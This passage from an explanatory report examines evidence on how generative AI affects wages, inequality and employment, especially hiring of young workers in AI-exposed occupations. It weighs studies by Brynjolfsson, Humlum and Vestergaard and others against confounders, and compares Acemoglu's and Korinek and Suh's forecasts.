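- If the firm keeps its price unchanged, customers buy no more. It needs only 87 workers and its owners keep the saving.

With this formula, employment does not change when ε = 1. Noy and Zhang think demand for programming could grow enormously if it became cheaper, but they are less sure about advertising. For technical support, ε is plausibly low, since people ask for help because something breaks, whether or not help is cheap.

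The calculation holds pay fixed, but pay rises when demand for workers strengthens and falls when it weakens, by an amount that depends on how readily people enter or leave the occupation. Let η be the percentage by which the labour supplied rises when pay rises by 1%. If wages are the only cost and competition keeps prices equal to costs, pay changes by a factor of A^((ε−1)/(ε+η)). With η = 1, the 15% productivity gain raises pay by about 5% at ε = 2 and cuts it by about 5% at ε = 0.5. If newcomers can enter more easily, with η = 4, the raise at ε = 2 shrinks to about 2%. In both cases where pay rises, most of the gain still goes to customers through lower prices.

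AI can make an occupation easier to enter. Noy and Zhang reason that experts become more valuable if only they can check the AI's code, but if basic knowledge is enough, many more people can do the job, and wages could fall even as productivity rises. Research cited in the 2026 edition supports this distinction. When technology takes over the expert tasks in a job, employment tends to grow and pay tends to fall. The opposite tends to happen when it takes over the simple tasks. The support tool supplied some of what the best workers knew, so by helping novices it could end up lowering pay across the occupation.

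### Which gaps may widen

The International AI Safety Report predicts that AI will narrow some income gaps and widen others. It suggests that pay gaps could shrink within office occupations, because less experienced workers often gain most from AI. The two experiments found that gaps in output narrowed, but the effect on pay is inferred. METR's trials and the Alibaba study also show that the most skilled workers sometimes gain nothing from AI or lose time using it, which narrows the gap without making anyone better off.

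The report expects AI to favour people in occupations that already pay well. In the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, exposure to AI in the United States peaks in occupations that pay about $90,000 a year and is much lower in poorly paid ones. The exposure scores are judgements, unlike the wage data, and neither shows whether AI will raise well-paid workers' incomes or compete with those workers. Whitney Zhang told MIT News that the right policy could be very different depending on whether AI raises the wages of lower-paid workers or of high earners.

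Women may also miss more of generative AI's benefits. Although they hold more of the exposed jobs, a meta-analysis cited in Bengio's report found them 24.6% less likely than men to use the technology.

The report also cites an IMF simulation in which AI widens the wage gap between well-paid and poorly paid occupations in rich countries by 10% within ten years. This result is only part of the modelling by Cazzaniga and colleagues, who fitted their model only to the United Kingdom, assumed that firms adopt AI to its full potential, and ran three scenarios.

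| Scenario | Inequality in labour income | Total income | National output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps well-suited occupations a little | Falls | Rises for top earners, through capital income | Almost +10% |
| AI helps them a lot | Rises | −2% for low earners, almost +8% at the top | Almost +10% |
| AI helps them a lot and raises productivity strongly | Rises | +2% for low earners, almost +14% at the top | +16% |

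Whether wage inequality rises therefore depends on an assumption about complementarity that nobody can yet check. In the first scenario, AI displaces so much well-paid work that the gap in labour income narrows. Bengio's report does not mention that scenario, and the 10% figure is better read as one possible outcome than as a forecast.

Income from capital is more unequal than income from work. The International AI Safety Report notes that the top 10% of earners typically receive most capital income, and that labour's share of income fell worldwide by about six percentage points between 1980 and 2022. These measurements cover a period almost entirely before generative AI. Past automation offers some support for the report's concern, because one study it cites attributes 50–70% of the rise in US wage inequality over four decades to falling relative wages among people who did routine work in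 heavily automated industries.

The IMF simulation adds less support than it seems to. Inequality in capital income rises in all three scenarios, but Cazzaniga and colleagues assumed that AI would cut the labour share by 5.5 percentage points, matching the fall in Britain from 1980 to 2014. The simulation can therefore show who would gain from such a fall, but not whether AI will cause one.

AI's effect on the gap between countries is the least certain. Rich countries have better infrastructure and more of the work that AI suits, and a study cited in the 2026 edition projects that AI could add more than twice as much to growth there as in low-income countries. AI improved the English of the support workers in the Philippines, most of all for those who had started with the weakest, which might help them compete for better-paid remote work. But Cazzaniga and colleagues give call centres as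 an example of work that AI could replace and that could move back to rich countries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed most workers for no more than five months after they got the tool, which is too short a time to see either outcome.

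## How to tell whether AI is costing jobs

The productivity experiments studied people who already had jobs, so they could not measure whether employers later hired fewer such workers. Counting jobs is not enough either, because employment in an occupation can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers need a comparison group of workers or firms that AI affected less to estimate what would have happened without it. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how researchers choose that group.

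### What was known in January 2025

The International AI Safety Report's main evidence of lost work came from *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2023), which studied a large online platform for freelancers. The paper compared the change in writers' work after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with the change over the same months in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. For example, if writers' earnings had fallen by 3% while the others' rose by 2%, the estimated effect would be about −5%.

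Within four months, writers had 2% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less a month than the comparison implied. Together, these figures suggest that they also earned about 3% less per job. Freelance work is a good place to look for early effects because clients can stop ordering at once, without notice or redundancy pay. For the same reason, the figures are a poor guide to salaried work. Later research cited in the report's 2026 edition found that demand for freelance work fell sharply in writing and translation but rose 24% in machine learning programming.

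The US firm survey in the 2025 report was more reassuring, since only 5% of the firms using AI said it had changed their headcount, and fewer than half of those had cut jobs. But the survey counted firms, not workers, so one large employer's cuts could outweigh growth at many small ones. A manager may also leave a vacancy unfilled without thinking of it as an effect of AI.

Far more people use AI now. In the 2025 report, 24% of US workers used generative AI at least weekly. The 2026 edition puts the share using general-purpose AI at 46% by mid-2025. The surveys asked different questions, so these figures don't measure the increase exactly. The 2025 report put adoption by US businesses at between 1.4% and 18%, depending on the industry. In August 2026, a newsletter from the staffing firm Kelly Education cited CNBC as putting average adoption across major developed economies at roughly 15–20%.

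### The gap among young workers

The latest payroll figures run to June 2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's β ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

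The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a decline of 13%. The rise from 13% to 19% is partly due to a change of method. The old figure came from a regression that controlled for shocks affecting a whole firm. On the new measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025.

This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. So most of the people affected were never displaced in the safety report's sense, and its evidence on what happens to dismissed workers does not apply to them directly. California may be a partial exception, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates there. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues,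 2026) now uses unemployment insurance claims to follow AI-related job loss in the state.

The type of AI use also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to Claude from those where people mainly work alongside it. A one-standard-deviation rise in handing tasks over was associated with a fall of about 10% in young workers' employment. Working alongside Claude showed no such link, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slightly higher employment. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed jobs, although the data leave out bonuses and shares.

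### How a flat total can hide the loss

Workers aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI in November 2022. The group that fell behind was therefore under 6% of the sample. Even if AI caused the group's entire shortfall, it would have lowered total employment by only about 1%, and employment in the sample grew by 6% over the period. For the same reason, Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread displacement.

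The main US study that found no effect could easily have missed a loss of this kind. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab, writing in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, measured how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. According to the key findings reproduced in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but this began before AI was widely used. Exposure to AI had no visible link to employment or unemployment. But if a software firm stops hiring graduates and hires the same number of experienced programmers instead, the mix of occupations doesn't change.

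Unemployment figures can also miss jobs lost to AI. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* attributes the drop mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the workforce. Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they have looked for work recently, so they leave out a graduate who puts off the search.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tried to correct for this. They used the US government's monthly household survey to compare graduates aged 22–25 in June to August 2026 with those of the previous four summers, with older graduates, and with young people who had no degree. Unemployment among the new graduates did not spike. Including people who wanted a job but were not searching made the rate almost two percentage points higher, but it still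 showed no significant increase in 2026.

This is good evidence that AI had not shut graduates out of work altogether by that summer. It is also consistent with a loss of particular jobs, because a graduate who hoped to write software but works in a shop still counts as employed.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

Other things besides AI changed around 2022. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Technology firms were also ending a pandemic hiring boom, and remote work had made it easier to move jobs elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these other explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, then adjusting for other features of the occupations.

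| Adjustment | Employment gap, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates probably explain only part of the gap, because they affect construction most, and construction has low exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate the effect on office work.

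Government records provide a separate check. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compared industries within states and found that early-career employment in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring fell immediately, which fits the release date but also casts some doubt on AI as the cause, because few firms could have reorganised around a new chatbot within months.

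The pandemic explanation fits the early part of the decline better than the later part. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and was back to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. If the decline had only been the end of a boom, it should have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 points. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference.

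Remote work is harder to rule out. The gap persists among jobs that people cannot do remotely, such as bank tellers and receptionists, which suggests that outsourcing and working from home do not explain all of it. But Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link with AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to payroll data, the link remained, so the answer seems to depend on the data. Fairlie and Wu found some connection between graduate unemployment in 2026 and the availability of remote work.

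Adjusting for education reduces the gap most, but this result is difficult to interpret. School closures may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would look like an effect of AI because exposed jobs employ more graduates. Alternatively, AI may replace the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The gap also appears in occupations with few graduates, so poorer schooling cannot fully explain it.

 

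A larger problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. In the government's American Community Survey, the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, with a range that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP sample. ADP's clients in the sample tend to be larger firms with more exposed jobs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised survey weights. Entry-level hiring in exposed jobs has probably weakened, and AI has probably contributed, but the 19% is not an estimate of AI's contribution.

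### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

Exposure scores cannot separate AI's effects from other influences on the same office jobs. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) avoided this problem by asking workers whether they used AI. Their latest survey, in late 2024, covered 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

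Two years after the release, the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. FlowingData (2025) reported that an earlier version had ruled out effects above 1%. Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than elsewhere. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline up to December 2024.

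The Danish comparison could still miss some effects. About 40% of workers had used chatbots even where their employer did not encourage it, so the study partly compares heavy use with lighter use. A firm without AI might hire less because it is losing customers to a rival that has it, or because it expects to adopt AI soon. The data also end before capable agents became available. The 2026 edition reports the Danish finding of no overall effect but cites an earlier paper by Humlum and Vestergaard about who uses ChatGPT.

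Two other studies in the 2026 edition suggest that AI is reducing junior hiring. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum used American résumés and job advertisements, and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to work with generative AI. They found that junior employment fell at those firms, mainly because the firms hired less. Humlum and Vestergaard question how well such advertisements reflect the use of ordinary chatbots, which firms can use without hiring a specialist. In the United Kingdom, Klein Teeselink found that firms whose staff were highly exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts. That study measured exposure rather than use, so its findings could have the same alternative explanations as the American payroll data.

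### Acemoglu's small number

Forecasts have to go beyond this record, and two prominent ones reach very different results. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, over ten years. The calculation multiplies three quantities:

- About 19.9% of US tasks are exposed to AI, based on the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.
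- Firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 0.199 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI saves 27% of labour costs in these tasks, the average of the 14% gain among support workers and the 40% time saving among writers. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the total saving is 14.4%.

The forecast productivity gain is 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66% over the decade, less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered it to 0.53% because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. The forecast does not cover jobs, but if AI changes under 5% of tasks in ten years, it cannot displace many workers.

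The 23% comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024), which compared the cost of building and running computer vision systems with the wages they would save. For example, a bakery might employ five bakers at $48,000 a year each, who spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A system that did all the checking would save $14,400 a year, too little to cover the cost of developing it.

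That reasoning applies poorly to general-purpose AI. A vision system often needs its own training data and engineering, whereas a bakery can pay for a chatbot by the month and use it for orders, letters and accounts. The 23% is therefore probably too low for office work. But even at 100%, Acemoglu's result would rise to only 2.9%. For the effect to be much larger, AI would also have to do more tasks and save more on each one.

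### How wages can rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which AI can do more tasks over time. It ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines automate the simpler ones first. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the point at which machines can do every task that people can. The scenarios include one that reaches AGI in 20 years and another that reaches it in five.

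Because the tasks complement one another, partial automation can help workers. If software drafts contracts almost for free but only a lawyer can approve them, more contracts need approval and the lawyer's time becomes more valuable. But as fewer tasks are left for humans, more workers compete for each one.

A simplified, invented economy shows the pattern. It has four machines for every worker, and a machine is as productive as a person at any task it can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing too little of another. If machines can do a share *s* of tasks, output per worker is Y = 1/(s²/4 + (1−s)²), and the wage is ((1−s) × Y)². These formulas hold until *s* reaches 80%.

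| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Wages more than double, then fall back to their starting level, even though output is by then five times as high. Once machines can do more than 80% of tasks, too few tasks are left to occupy everyone, so some people do work that machines can also do and earn only what a machine would. With 16 machines per worker, the wage would peak at 6.6 times its starting level and return to that level when machines could do about 94% of tasks. Investment can therefore raise wages and delay their fall, but in Korinek and Suh's model it prevents the fall only if some tasks always remain too complex for machines.

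### How much of the work can agents do?

The two forecasts differ mainly in the share of tasks they assume AI will affect. Acemoglu assumes a small share over ten years, while Korinek and Suh allow for it to approach all tasks. AI agents that can finish a day's software work already exceed the abilities assumed in the 2023 ratings behind Acemoglu's first estimate.

It is harder to tell how close they are to the other extreme. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Patwardhan and colleagues, in which AI systems matched or beat industry professionals nearly half of the time on a fixed set of economically valuable tasks. Newer systems would probably do better, but a fixed set of tasks leaves out parts of a job, such as noticing what needs doing.

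AI can also threaten a job without doing it as well as a person, because an employer might accept slightly worse work at a much lower price. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages stay up only while there are enough tasks that machines cannot do, and it is unclear how long that will last.

Steady or rising wages over the next few years would not show which forecast is right, because they would fit both Acemoglu's and the early stages of Korinek and Suh's. In the hypothetical economy, a worker earns the same when machines can do 80% of the tasks as when they can do none, and earns the most in between.
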